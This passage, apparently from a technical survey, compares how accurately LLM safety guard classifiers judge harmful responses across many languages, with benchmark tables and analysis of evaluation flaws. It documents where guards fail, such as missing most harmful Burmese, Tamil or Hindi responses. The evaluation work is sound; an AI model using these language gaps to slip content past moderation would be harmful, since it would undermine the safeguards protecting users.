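A developer's own test also uses that developer's harm taxonomy, which tends to favor its guard. Meta acknowledges this and left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 results for that reason. The English tests of the other two guards give an idea of the effect. WildGuard has an F1 of 75.4 on its developers' response test but 65.6 on Google's, where the ShieldGemma models score between 74.3 and 75.8. GPT-4, which neither team trained, drops less between the two tests, from 77.3 to 71.3, although the teams used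 different versions of it.

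## Accuracy in widely spoken languages

PolyGuardPrompts is the best public test for comparing languages, because it has the same conversations with the same labels in all 17 of its languages. On this test, guards that Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 and 2025 have a lower response F1 in other languages than in English. The average drop ranges from about 4 points for Llama Guard 3 to 13 for Llama Guard 4. Some newer guards score almost as well in other languages as in English, although several of them still score lower in Hindi and Thai.

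### Gaps on PolyGuardPrompts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from October 2025, gives response F1 for most of the well-known guards. The numbers in parentheses are differences from English.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Average of 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 62.6 (−7.1) | 62.8 (−6.9) | 64.0 (−5.7) | 65.8 (−3.9) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 46.8 (−19.6) | 56.0 (−10.4) | 51.9 (−14.5) | 53.4 (−13.0) |
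| WildGuard | 74.5 | 44.4 (−30.1) | 70.8 (−3.7) | 65.2 (−9.3) | 63.5 (−11.0) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 51.3 | 43.6 (−7.7) | 46.9 (−4.4) | 44.5 (−6.8) | 46.8 (−4.5) |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 53.9 | 50.1 (−3.8) | 49.9 (−4.0) | 48.2 (−5.7) | 50.4 (−3.5) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.7 | 77.2 (−0.5) | 70.4 (−7.3) | 73.6 (−4.1) | 74.0 (−3.7) |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 79.3 | 78.6 (−0.7) | 76.1 (−3.2) | 76.0 (−3.3) | 77.7 (−1.6) |

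PolyGuard-Qwen is the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. The Qwen Team reports an average of 78.1 for its 4-billion-parameter guard by taking the better of the strict and loose mode scores in each column. The 77.7 above is the average for strict mode alone, calculated from the published columns. All the averages include English, so the gaps without English are slightly larger.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because an F1 near 70 on this test has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±4 points. Llama Guard 3 may be no worse in Arabic than in Korean, but a drop of 10 points or more is too large to be due to chance.

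The largest drop in F1 is WildGuard's in Arabic, from 74.5 to 44.4. A guard that flagged every response would score 28. WildGuard's safety training was only in English, yet it scores between 71.0 and 71.8 in Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. It beats Llama Guard 3 in eight of the nine languages that the Qwen Team lists separately, including French, Italian and Spanish, which Meta specifically trained Llama Guard 3 to handle. Llama Guard 3 has the higher average only because WildGuard does so badly in Arabic and in some of the languages not listed separately. Judging by F1, a company with customers in Spain and Italy might do better with WildGuard.

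Llama Guard 4 is newer than Llama Guard 3 but scores 3.3 points lower in English and 12.4 points lower on average. It loses more than 10 points in each of the eight other languages reported individually, including French, Italian and Spanish, which Meta lists as supported. In Meta's own test, the guard also caught far fewer harmful replies in other languages than in English.

A guard can have a small gap between English and other languages because it is about equally poor in all of them. ShieldGemma-9B scores an average of only 4.5 points lower in other languages than in English, a drop about as small as Llama Guard 3's, but its English score is 51.3, which is lower than Llama Guard 4's score in Korean. Ranking guards by this gap would also put ShieldGemma-27B above PolyGuard-Qwen, even though PolyGuard-Qwen scores more than 20 points higher on average.

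ShieldGemma's low English score also suggests that much of its trouble with this test is unrelated to language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a guard from an Alibaba research group, lists a response score of 86.0 for ShieldGemma-9B on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text such as insults and slurs. That is the fourth-best result of 16, which suggests that the guard is much better suited to toxic language than to the broader range of harm in PolyGuardPrompts.

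PolyGuard-Qwen and Qwen3Guard-4B, the two guards trained on many languages, show a different pattern. PolyGuard-Qwen does almost as well in Arabic as in English, and its weakest languages are Chinese and Russian (70.4 in both). Its training data closely resemble this test, which probably raises its scores in every language. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-4B scores at most 3.3 points lower in the other listed languages than in English. In loose mode, it scores 77.7 in English and averages 77.9 in the other 16 languages.

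### What the averages hide

The Qwen Team pools eight of the 17 languages under "Others": Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai. Guards tend to do fairly well in European languages, and six of the eight are European, so the pooled score can be fairly high even if a guard fails in Hindi and Thai.

WildGuard scores 58.8 on this group. If it scored 68 in each of the six European languages, a little below its results in French and Spanish, it would have to average about 31 in Hindi and Thai. The real gap may be smaller, but the pooled score is consistent with one this large.

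Joshi and colleagues ran several guards on the same responses and reported Hindi and Thai separately. Their scores for the two Llama Guards and PolyGuard-Qwen are within 2.5 points of the Qwen Team's in the languages both teams report, so the two sets of results can reasonably be read together.

| Guard | English | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.1 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
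| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 74.3 | 56.7 | 46.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual guard | 74.3 | 72.3 | 71.6 |

Llama Guard 4 does worse in Hindi than in Arabic (46.3), although Meta officially supports Hindi and not Arabic, so official support is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Granite Guardian, an IBM guard with 8 billion parameters, scores about 70 or more in German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese but loses 28 points in Thai. A later version, 3.3, improved to 65.4 in Hindi but only to 47.9 in Thai.

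The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, from November 2026, has the highest published average on this test, 83.1. Lenin and colleagues give its response F1 in every language:

| Language | F1 | Language | F1 | Language | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4 | Portuguese | 85.9 | Arabic | 82.7 |
| English | 87.1 | German | 85.3 | Korean | 82.5 |
| Italian | 86.6 | Dutch | 85.2 | Czech | 82.1 |
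| Swedish | 86.2 | Chinese | 83.5 | Thai | 73.9 |
| French | 86.0 | Japanese | 83.4 | Hindi | 64.2 |
| Polish | 85.9 | Russian | 83.3 | | |

Fifteen of the 17 scores lie between 82.1 and 88.4, but Thai is 13 points below English and Hindi is 23 points below. If Lenin and colleagues had pooled the same eight languages as the Qwen Team, they would have reported 81.1 for "Others", which would have hidden Hindi's score of 64.2.

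Bad Hindi translations in the test are unlikely to be the main cause of HaloGuard's weakness in Hindi, because PolyGuard-Qwen judges the same Hindi texts and loses only 2.8 points. Both models were trained on the same multilingual data. One difference is size, as HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters and PolyGuard-Qwen has 7 billion. HaloGuard's weakness in Hindi is also surprising because its developers gave it extra training based on its mistakes on this test.

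### Other test sets

Joshi and colleagues also report response F1 on the main Nemotron test set, which covers nine languages:

| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard-Qwen | NVIDIA's English guard | NVIDIA's multilingual guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.3 | 64.2 | 80.9 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Spanish | 61.6 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 86.6 |
| German | 60.3 | 60.3 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
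| French | 60.1 | 58.3 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | 55.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 84.7 |
| Japanese | 60.5 | 56.7 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| Arabic | 58.5 | 57.2 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 55.0 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 85.2 |
| Thai | 58.9 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 85.0 |

Both Llama Guards have an F1 of about 64 in English, slightly less than the 65 or so that a guard would get by flagging every response. Because about half of the responses in this set are harmful, a guard that caught half of the harmful ones and flagged only 5% of the safe ones would also score about 64. An F1 in the 50s or 60s on a test with this mix is therefore weak evidence of whether a guard is useful.

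The gaps between English and other languages are smaller on the Nemotron set than on PolyGuardPrompts. Llama Guard 4's average across the eight languages other than English is 7.2 points below its English score on the Nemotron set and 14.7 points below on PolyGuardPrompts. The gaps are 4.3 and 5.6 points for Llama Guard 3, and 0.5 and 3.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen. The mix of responses may explain part of the difference. PolyGuardPrompts has a far larger share of safe responses, so more false alarms outside English would lower F1 much more there.

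Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 both do best in English on both tests. Llama Guard 4's next-best languages on both tests are German, French and Spanish, ahead of the other five. Llama Guard 3's second-best language on the Nemotron set is Hindi, which is one of its weaker languages on PolyGuardPrompts. But its non-English scores on the Nemotron set are all within 3.6 points of each other, so their order is mostly noise.

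The gaps are similar on NVIDIA's separate set of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 4 scores 79.6 in English and averages 69.0 in the other eight languages, while Llama Guard 3 scores 82.3 in English and averages 77.1 in the other eight. Both models score lowest in Thai.

There is more evidence for Chinese. The Qwen Team used its own translation system to translate several English response tests, including BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels, and XSTest, which consists mostly of harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard's score falls from 84.4 in English to 75.4 in Chinese on BeaverTails, and from 94.7 to 83.2 on XSTest. It loses only 3.7 points in Chinese on PolyGuardPrompts, so that test alone would probably make WildGuard look safer for Chinese users than it is. Llama Guard 3 loses less than 2 points on both BeaverTails and XSTest. Qwen3Guard-4B in strict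 mode loses 3.3 points on XSTest and nothing on BeaverTails.

A guard's score can also depend on the translation. One of these Chinese tests is the Qwen Team's translation of the WildGuardMix test set, the English source of PolyGuardPrompts, so the same conversations exist in two Chinese versions, one by Qwen's system and one by GPT-4o. Llama Guard 3 scores 66.8 on Qwen's version and 62.8 on GPT-4o's, while ShieldGemma-9B scores 42.8 on Qwen's and 46.9 on GPT-4o's. For the other guards in the first table, the two scores differ by less than 3 points. Changing the translation can thus change a guard's score by about as much as Llama Guard 3's average gap from English.

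All of these responses were originally in English. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write responses directly in 12 languages, with a separate version for Canadian French. They based the test on rules from regional AI laws and guidelines, and deliberately made the responses borderline. Five language models labeled each response against the relevant rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Human annotators gave the same label as the dataset 72.6% of the time, so even people find these cases difficult.

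Most guards fail almost completely on these responses. Across all languages, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 10, Llama Guard 4 has 5, Qwen3Guard-4B has 4 and PolyGuard-Qwen has 33. The main reason may be the definition of harm rather than the language, since a guard with a fixed taxonomy has no information about what a particular regulation forbids. Two guards that receive the relevant rule with each response score much higher, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at 61 and the researchers' own BabelGuard-7B at 66.

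Zhao and colleagues list scores by language only for BabelGuard-7B. It scores 66 in English and between 62 (German) and 68 (Spanish and French) in the other languages, so it has no advantage in English. However, each language has its own rules and responses, so some sets may be easier than others.

### How far newer guards have closed the gap

NVIDIA's two guards offer the clearest comparison of English and multilingual safety training because they share a base model. The earlier one learned safety classification from English data, and the later one from data in nine languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, the average gap between English and the other eight languages shrank from 8.2 points to 1.6. Response F1 rose from 63.3 to 73.7 in Arabic, from 62.2 to 72.0 in Japanese and from 64.7 to 72.3 in Hindi, but fell from 75.8 to 74.3 in English. The later guard was also trained on new examples of jailbreaks,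 so the added languages may not account for all of the improvement.

A guard doesn't seem to need training in every language it will face. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of their guard on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each on 17. With only English and Hindi, response F1 on PolyGuardPrompts averaged 68.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 73.3, and training on 12 languages brought no further gain (73.2). These averages could hide lower scores in individual languages.

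Larger guard models aren't necessarily much more accurate. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.2 on PolyGuardPrompts, about the same as PolyGuard-Qwen, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 77.6, no better than the 4-billion-parameter version. Asking a guard to reason before it answers doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Granite Guardian 3.3 averaged 67.9 across nine languages without written reasoning and 61.2 with it.

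Several teams have published scores for the newest guards, using different test procedures. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a response F1 on PolyGuardPrompts of 79.2 for its own 8-billion-parameter guard, 78.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B in strict mode and 74.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its developers tested all the competing guards themselves. The lead over Qwen3Guard is too small to matter much.

Lenin and colleagues quote another set of scores from a 2026 paper by Calvi and colleagues on Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters. On a slightly different sample of PolyGuardPrompts, Shieldstral scored 78.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.0. The paper also reports WildGuardMix test set scores of 80.4 for Shieldstral and 80.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which can stand in for the missing English scores. On that basis, the gaps between English and the multilingual average are about 2 points for Shieldstral and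 1 point for gpt-oss-safeguard. These figures don't show how accurate either guard is in Hindi or Thai.

HaloGuard's 83.1 isn't comparable with the other guards' scores because HaloGuard had extra training on mistakes from this test. That training raised its overall score, but its average is still 4 points below its English score, a wider gap than Qwen3Guard's.

On PolyGuardPrompts, the best guards that did not train on their mistakes from the test now score around 78 to 80. Those whose English scores can be compared do about as well in English, so language may no longer be their main problem on this test. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to disputed labels, since the people who labeled the original English responses often disagreed.

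### When reports disagree about the same guard

Five reports give a response F1 on PolyGuardPrompts for one or more of the same guards:

| Guard | Kumar and colleagues | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Shieldstral paper | *YuFeng-XGuard* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.7 | 65.8 | – | 66.3 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 49 |
| WildGuard | – | 63.5 | 65.3 | 66.1 | – |
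| ShieldGemma-9B | – | 46.8 | 31.8 | 41.0 | – |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 57 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | – | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | – | – | 80.0 | 74.8 | 75 |

Most of the scores in the first four columns agree to within 3 points. The exceptions are ShieldGemma-9B, which ranges from 31.8 to 46.8, and gpt-oss-safeguard. In the last column, PolyGuard-Qwen drops to 57, 17 points below the score in its own paper.

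Differences in the sample can't explain much of this. The Shieldstral paper used 29,240 responses, 187 more than the 29,053 that have a label. Even if ShieldGemma-9B had mislabeled all 187, its F1 would have fallen by only about a point. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, PolyGuard-Qwen trailed BabelGuard-7B by 8 to 13 points, so chance accounts for a few points at most. An unusually hard sample should also have lowered the other guards' scores by about as much, but Llama Guard 3 scored only about 3 points lower than elsewhere.

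The difference between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes also cannot explain its drop from about 78 to 71, because the 8-billion-parameter version scores 78.0 in strict mode and 78.2 in loose mode in the *YuFeng-XGuard* results.

How the testers presented the text to the guard is a more likely cause. The published templates for BabelGuard have one field for the text to judge, not separate fields for a request and a response. If Zhao and colleagues gave the other guards only the response, they removed context that response classification depends on. PolyGuard-Qwen might lose more accuracy than most because it was trained to read both parts of a conversation.

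Parsing is another possibility. PolyGuard writes several verdicts at once, on the request, on the response and on whether the response is a refusal. A program that picked out the verdict on the request by mistake would count many harmless refusals as flagged. Suppose that 45% of the requests are harmful, that the guard flags exactly those, and that every harmful response follows a harmful request. With 16.6% of responses harmful, the F1 would be

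100 × 2 × 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.45) ≈ 54

This is close to the 57 that Zhao and colleagues report, but it doesn't prove that they read the wrong verdict. On the Nemotron responses, Zhao and colleagues report 85 for PolyGuard-Qwen, higher than the 80.4 that Joshi and colleagues found. That mistake would affect the score less there if most harmful requests in the set receive harmful replies.

Kumar and colleagues had a related problem when they scored rival guards for the PolyGuard paper. They considered that these guards didn't explicitly support classifying responses, so as an approximation they ran each guard on the request and response together. This could lower the score of a guard that reacts to a harmful request even when the assistant refuses it. The approximation seems to have made no difference for Llama Guard 3, which does have a built-in response task, since the Qwen Team got almost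 exactly the same score. DuoGuard, a small guard, scored only 38.0 in the PolyGuard paper, and there is no similar check on that result. Zhao and colleagues report 45, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, which is probably larger than the one Kumar and colleagues tested.

Testers have more choices to make with ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard, because both need a written policy that says what counts as harmful. The same ShieldGemma model will score differently if a tester combines all its policies in one prompt, leaves one out or sets a different threshold. The *YuFeng-XGuard* developers tested ShieldGemma with the policies from its own paper but gave gpt-oss-safeguard the labeling rules for their own guard's training data. Those rules don't necessarily match the labels in PolyGuardPrompts, which may be why gpt-oss-safeguard scored 74.8 on it in the *YuFeng-XGuard* paper and 80.0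 in the Shieldstral paper.

Such choices can reverse the ranking of two guards. PolyGuard-Qwen beats Llama Guard 3 by 8 to 10 points in three of the reports and loses to it by 6 in the fourth. The size of a difference can also change. ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 4 differ by 7 points in the Qwen Team's results and by 23 in the Shieldstral paper. These disagreements are larger than most guards' average gap from English, so a gap is meaningful only if the same team measured both scores using the same procedure.

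## Accuracy in Southeast Asian, Indic and African languages

Several guards do badly in Hindi and Thai on PolyGuardPrompts, even though developers have far more training text in those languages than in Burmese, Konkani or Ewe. Three newer test sets cover 32 languages besides English, many of them lower-resource. On these tests, some older guards miss more than half of the harmful responses in Burmese, while two newer ones do almost as well in Burmese as in English. The three sets measure slightly different things, so scores can't be compared across regions.

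### Southeast Asian languages

The general part of SEA-SafeguardBench has the same 600 responses in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Fluent speakers edited every translation, so translation errors should distort the results less than in tests that use only machine translation.

Tasawong and colleagues report that AUPRC for responses was 5.7 points lower on average in the seven Southeast Asian languages than in English, though the scores they list for 20 models average out to a drop of 5.3 points. Eleven of the 20 are dedicated guards, and the other nine are general chat models, such as GPT-4o, instructed to label each response. The guards lost 7.1 points on average and the chat models 3.1. Safety training on mostly English examples may have weakened the ability in other languages that the guards got from their base models. Size is another possible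 reason, since most of the chat models are larger than any of the open guards.

In February 2026, the same group released its own guard for the region. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, tested it on the same responses and added results by language for Qwen3Guard. These are the AUPRC scores for responses, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma-9B | PolyGuard-Qwen | Qwen3Guard-8B | SEA-Guard-12B |
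|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Indonesian | 89.9 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Vietnamese | 89.5 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Malay | 88.9 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Thai | 88.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 89.5 |
| Tamil | 87.3 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Tagalog | 85.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
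| Burmese | 77.2 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 42, because 42% of the responses are harmful. Qwen3Guard and SEA-Guard score close to 90 in every language. Llama Guard 3's score drops little except in Burmese, where it falls 15 points. Llama Guard 4's score falls about 23 points in both Tamil and Burmese, and it is lower than the older Llama Guard 3's in all eight languages.

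Tasawong and colleagues name Tamil and Burmese as the hardest languages. Burmese is clearly the hardest for the eleven dedicated guards, which average about 63 in Burmese and 82 in English. But these guards score about the same in Tagalog as in Tamil, averaging about 71 or 72 in each. Tagalog looks easier when all the models are included because the chat models score better on it.

The dedicated guards average 80 in Thai, nearly as high as in English, which is surprising because several of them did poorly in Thai on PolyGuardPrompts. The human editing may have produced clearer Thai text, or these 600 responses may contain fewer of the cases that guards tend to get wrong in Thai.

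Small guards do worst in Burmese. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has an AUPRC of 45 and the smallest PolyGuard has 43, so both rank Burmese responses little better than chance. LionGuard 2, a lightweight guard made for Singapore, gets 47, and Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, gets 48.

### From rankings to verdicts

AUPRC covers only the ranking, so the next table gives F1 for the same responses, with the false-positive rate in parentheses.

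| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma-9B | PolyGuard-Qwen | Qwen3Guard-8B | SEA-Guard-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5 (7.4%) | 76.1 (6.9%) | 64.6 (8.6%) | 76.4 (32.1%) | 82.2 (22.9%) | 79.9 (27.2%) |
| Indonesian | 76.8 (4.9%) | 68.9 (4.9%) | 61.3 (7.4%) | 74.8 (27.8%) | 81.3 (23.5%) | 80.6 (25.2%) |
| Vietnamese | 74.6 (7.7%) | 68.1 (4.9%) | 61.4 (7.2%) | 75.9 (29.8%) | 79.7 (26.6%) | 80.3 (26.6%) |
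| Malay | 73.4 (6.9%) | 64.4 (2.9%) | 60.2 (7.4%) | 75.3 (28.7%) | 80.4 (25.2%) | 80.4 (25.8%) |
| Thai | 74.0 (5.7%) | 64.1 (3.4%) | 62.9 (7.4%) | 79.0 (21.5%) | 80.9 (23.5%) | 80.3 (22.9%) |
| Tamil | 74.3 (7.7%) | 57.8 (29.5%) | 60.7 (6.9%) | 66.2 (27.2%) | 78.1 (25.5%) | 79.5 (26.6%) |
| Tagalog | 72.4 (9.5%) | 53.9 (7.2%) | 63.9 (7.4%) | 71.0 (30.7%) | 78.8 (27.2%) | 79.5 (28.4%) |
| Burmese | 56.6 (7.4%) | 45.0 (10.9%) | 41.5 (4.6%) | 64.1 (39.5%) | 79.3 (21.8%) | 78.0 (28.9%) |

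A guard that flagged all 600 responses as harmful would have an F1 of 59. Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma-9B all score below that in Burmese, and Llama Guard 4 also scores below it in Tamil and Tagalog.

These figures imply that Llama Guard 3's recall is about 73% in English and 44% in Burmese, with an FPR of 7.4% in both. The guard therefore misses about 68 of the 251 harmful responses in English and about 142 in Burmese. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an F1 of 3.1 in Burmese, which means it catches only 4 of the 251.

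Llama Guard 4 fails in different ways in different languages. In Malay and Thai it flags fewer responses, both harmful and harmless, than in English, and its recall falls from about 67% to 49%. In Tamil its recall falls to about 57% while its false positive rate rises to 29.5%, so changing the threshold could not restore the accuracy it has in English.

A lower threshold might help elsewhere. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B reached their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, instead of the usual 0.5.

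Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, has one of the larger drops in recall on this test, although its F1 changes little, from 79.2 in English to 77.1 in Burmese. Its FPR falls from 26.4% to 8.0%, so its recall must have fallen too, from about 90% to about 70%.

### Whether the test rewards judging the response

The guards with the most consistent scores also raise many false alarms. Qwen3Guard flags 22% to 27% of the safe responses, and SEA-Guard-12B flags 23% to 29%. Everyday traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because 100 of the 349 safe responses in this test are replies to harmful requests, which ordinary users rarely make.

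The make-up of the test causes a more serious problem. Of the 251 harmful responses, 249 follow a harmful request. A guard that ignored the responses and flagged every reply to a harmful request would catch those 249 and wrongly flag 100 safe replies. Its F1 would be

100 × 2 × 249 / (2 × 249 + 2 + 100) = 83.0

This is higher than any score in the table. Such a guard would have an FPR of 28.7%, close to the rates of PolyGuard-Qwen and SEA-Guard. The similar rates don't prove that these guards base their labels on the request instead of the response, but a high F1 here can't rule it out. A guard that is accurate on Burmese requests but inaccurate on Burmese responses could still score well on this test.

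The mix of harmful and safe examples also makes it harder to compare the two tasks. Every model scores lower on responses than on requests, and Tasawong and colleagues conclude from this that responses are harder to classify. But 58% of the requests are harmful, compared with only 42% of the responses, so even random scores would give an AUPRC 16 points higher for requests.

### What regional training adds

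SEA-Guard comes in sizes of 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 870,000 synthetic examples per language, all on topics specific to Southeast Asia, such as local festivals, food and politics. Language models generated the requests and responses. To label each example, the developers had a model reason through it ten times and averaged the results.

Native speakers then reviewed a sample and rated 79.5% of it as good in both language and labeling, 12.3% as correctly labeled but awkwardly written, and 8.2% as poor in both respects. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

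This training made SEA-Guard-12B very consistent across languages, with a response F1 between 78.0 and 80.6 in all eight. Its average of 79.8 is slightly below Qwen3Guard's 80.1, but it beats Qwen3Guard on the requests in the same test, with an average F1 of 86.3 against 83.5.

This test is outside SEA-Guard's specialty, since its training data contained no general safety examples. The developers say adding such examples improved general scores in preliminary experiments but made the guard worse on the cultural content it was built for.

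The SEA-Guard paper lists an English response AUPRC of 68.8 in its main results for the version of PolyGuard built on the Ministral model, but 87.5 in its detailed results. The higher figure is probably right, because it also appears in the original SEA-SafeguardBench results. By that figure, PolyGuard is about 6 points worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English, whereas the lower figure would make it look about equally good in both.

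### Indic languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to extend NVIDIA's Nemotron safety data to ten South Asian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as a guard model on these languages and English.

IndicGuard's scores on responses hardly vary by language, at 89.4 in English and between 87.9 and 89.0 in the other ten languages. Averaged over all eleven, it scores 86.9 on general content, 82.5 on content adapted to a culture and 93.6 on jailbreaks. Since the training and test data come from the same source, these scores probably overstate how well the guard would handle responses from other sources.

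These figures are also a different kind of F1 from the one used so far. Bramhecha and colleagues define their main metric as weighted F1, which combines the F1 for harmful responses with the F1 for safe ones. If p is the share of responses that are harmful, then

weighted F1 = p × F1<sub>harmful</sub> + (1 − p) × F1<sub>safe</sub>

The invented guard A from the first section missed 40% of the harmful responses and had an F1 of 70.6, but its weighted F1 is 91.1 because its F1 for the safe class is 95.1. A reader who mistook 91.1 for an ordinary F1 would think the guard excellent.

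Weighted F1 can also be lower than ordinary F1. With equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, a guard that flagged everything would have an ordinary F1 of 67 but a weighted F1 of only 33. IndicGuard's 89 therefore can't be compared with Qwen3Guard's 80 on the Southeast Asian responses. Converting between the two scores would require the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts in each class.

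Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard in six languages left out of its training. For these languages they report macro F1, which weights the two classes equally.

| Language left out of training | Macro F1, responses | Accuracy, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 84.3 | 84.4% |
| Assamese | 84.1 | 84.3% |
| Maithili | 82.8 | 82.9% |
| Sanskrit | 81.6 | 81.6% |
| Dogri | 80.5 | 80.5% |
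| Konkani | 78.1 | 78.2% |

Accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that were correct, so the guard mislabeled more than a fifth of the Konkani responses. Bramhecha and colleagues report a drop of roughly 4–8% from the training languages, but the drops in their response scores range more widely, from about 4 points in Nepali to about 10 in Konkani.

Even so, some of what the guard learned evidently carries over to languages outside its safety training. The conditions were favorable, because all six languages are closely related to ones it was trained on. Five of them use the same script as Hindi and Marathi, and Assamese uses nearly the same script as Bengali. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the guard would do in an unrelated language.

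IndicGuard beats its baseline, NVIDIA's multilingual guard from *CultureGuard*, by about 5.6 points of macro F1 on average, a figure that appears to cover requests and responses together. Hindi is the only Indic language in the NVIDIA guard's safety training, so for the other Indic languages the comparison is between a guard trained for the language and one that wasn't. The result shows that training on translated data helps, but not how IndicGuard compares with a broader guard such as Qwen3Guard.

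Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard never flagged a safe request on XSTest, but this result may be based on a single request. They report an accuracy of 58.67% on all of the test's requests and 58.57% on the unsafe ones. If the guard got every safe request right, those two figures can be so close only if almost none of the requests counted as safe. The percentages fit exactly if 449 of XSTest's 450 requests counted as unsafe and one as safe, although the published test has 250 safe requests.

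### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The guard receives a written policy and a conversation between a user and an AI agent, and decides whether the agent's replies comply with that policy, which is a narrower question than whether they are harmful.

In an earlier project led by Google, 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote requests meant to expose weaknesses in AI models. For each of the selected English requests, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the topic and country. Two other language models then wrote conversations of three to five turns, with one version in which the agent follows all the rules and another in which it breaks at least one.

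A violation of this kind may not be harmful under Llama Guard's taxonomy. For example, one of the requests concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the risks of smoking. A policy might require the agent to correct that belief and suggest seeing a health worker. A polite but vague answer would break that policy, but it would contain nothing that a general-purpose guard should block.

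Abdullahi and colleagues ran the test in three settings: with the policy and conversation both in English, with an English policy and a conversation in an African language, and with both in the African language. The scores are F1, pooled over the ten languages.

| Model | All in English | Local conversation, English policy | All in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
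| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual guard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (a chat model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard 3 falls from 50.2 in English to 37.6 when everything is in the local language. Its low English score shows that the task suits it poorly, because its developers trained it to apply a fixed list of harms. If half of the conversations contain violations, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score below that in every setting, including English. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would recognize harmful content such as criminal instructions written in Yoruba.

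The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are more informative because the model always works from a written policy. The 20-billion-parameter version is nearly perfect in English. It loses 12 points when the conversation is in an African language and another 7 when the policy is too. With the same two changes, the larger version loses 14 points and then 30.

This matters because developers can choose the policy's language, whatever language their users write in. Keeping the policy in English is clearly better with gpt-oss-safeguard, but DynaGuard, another guard that accepts custom policies, scores almost 8 points higher with a translated policy.

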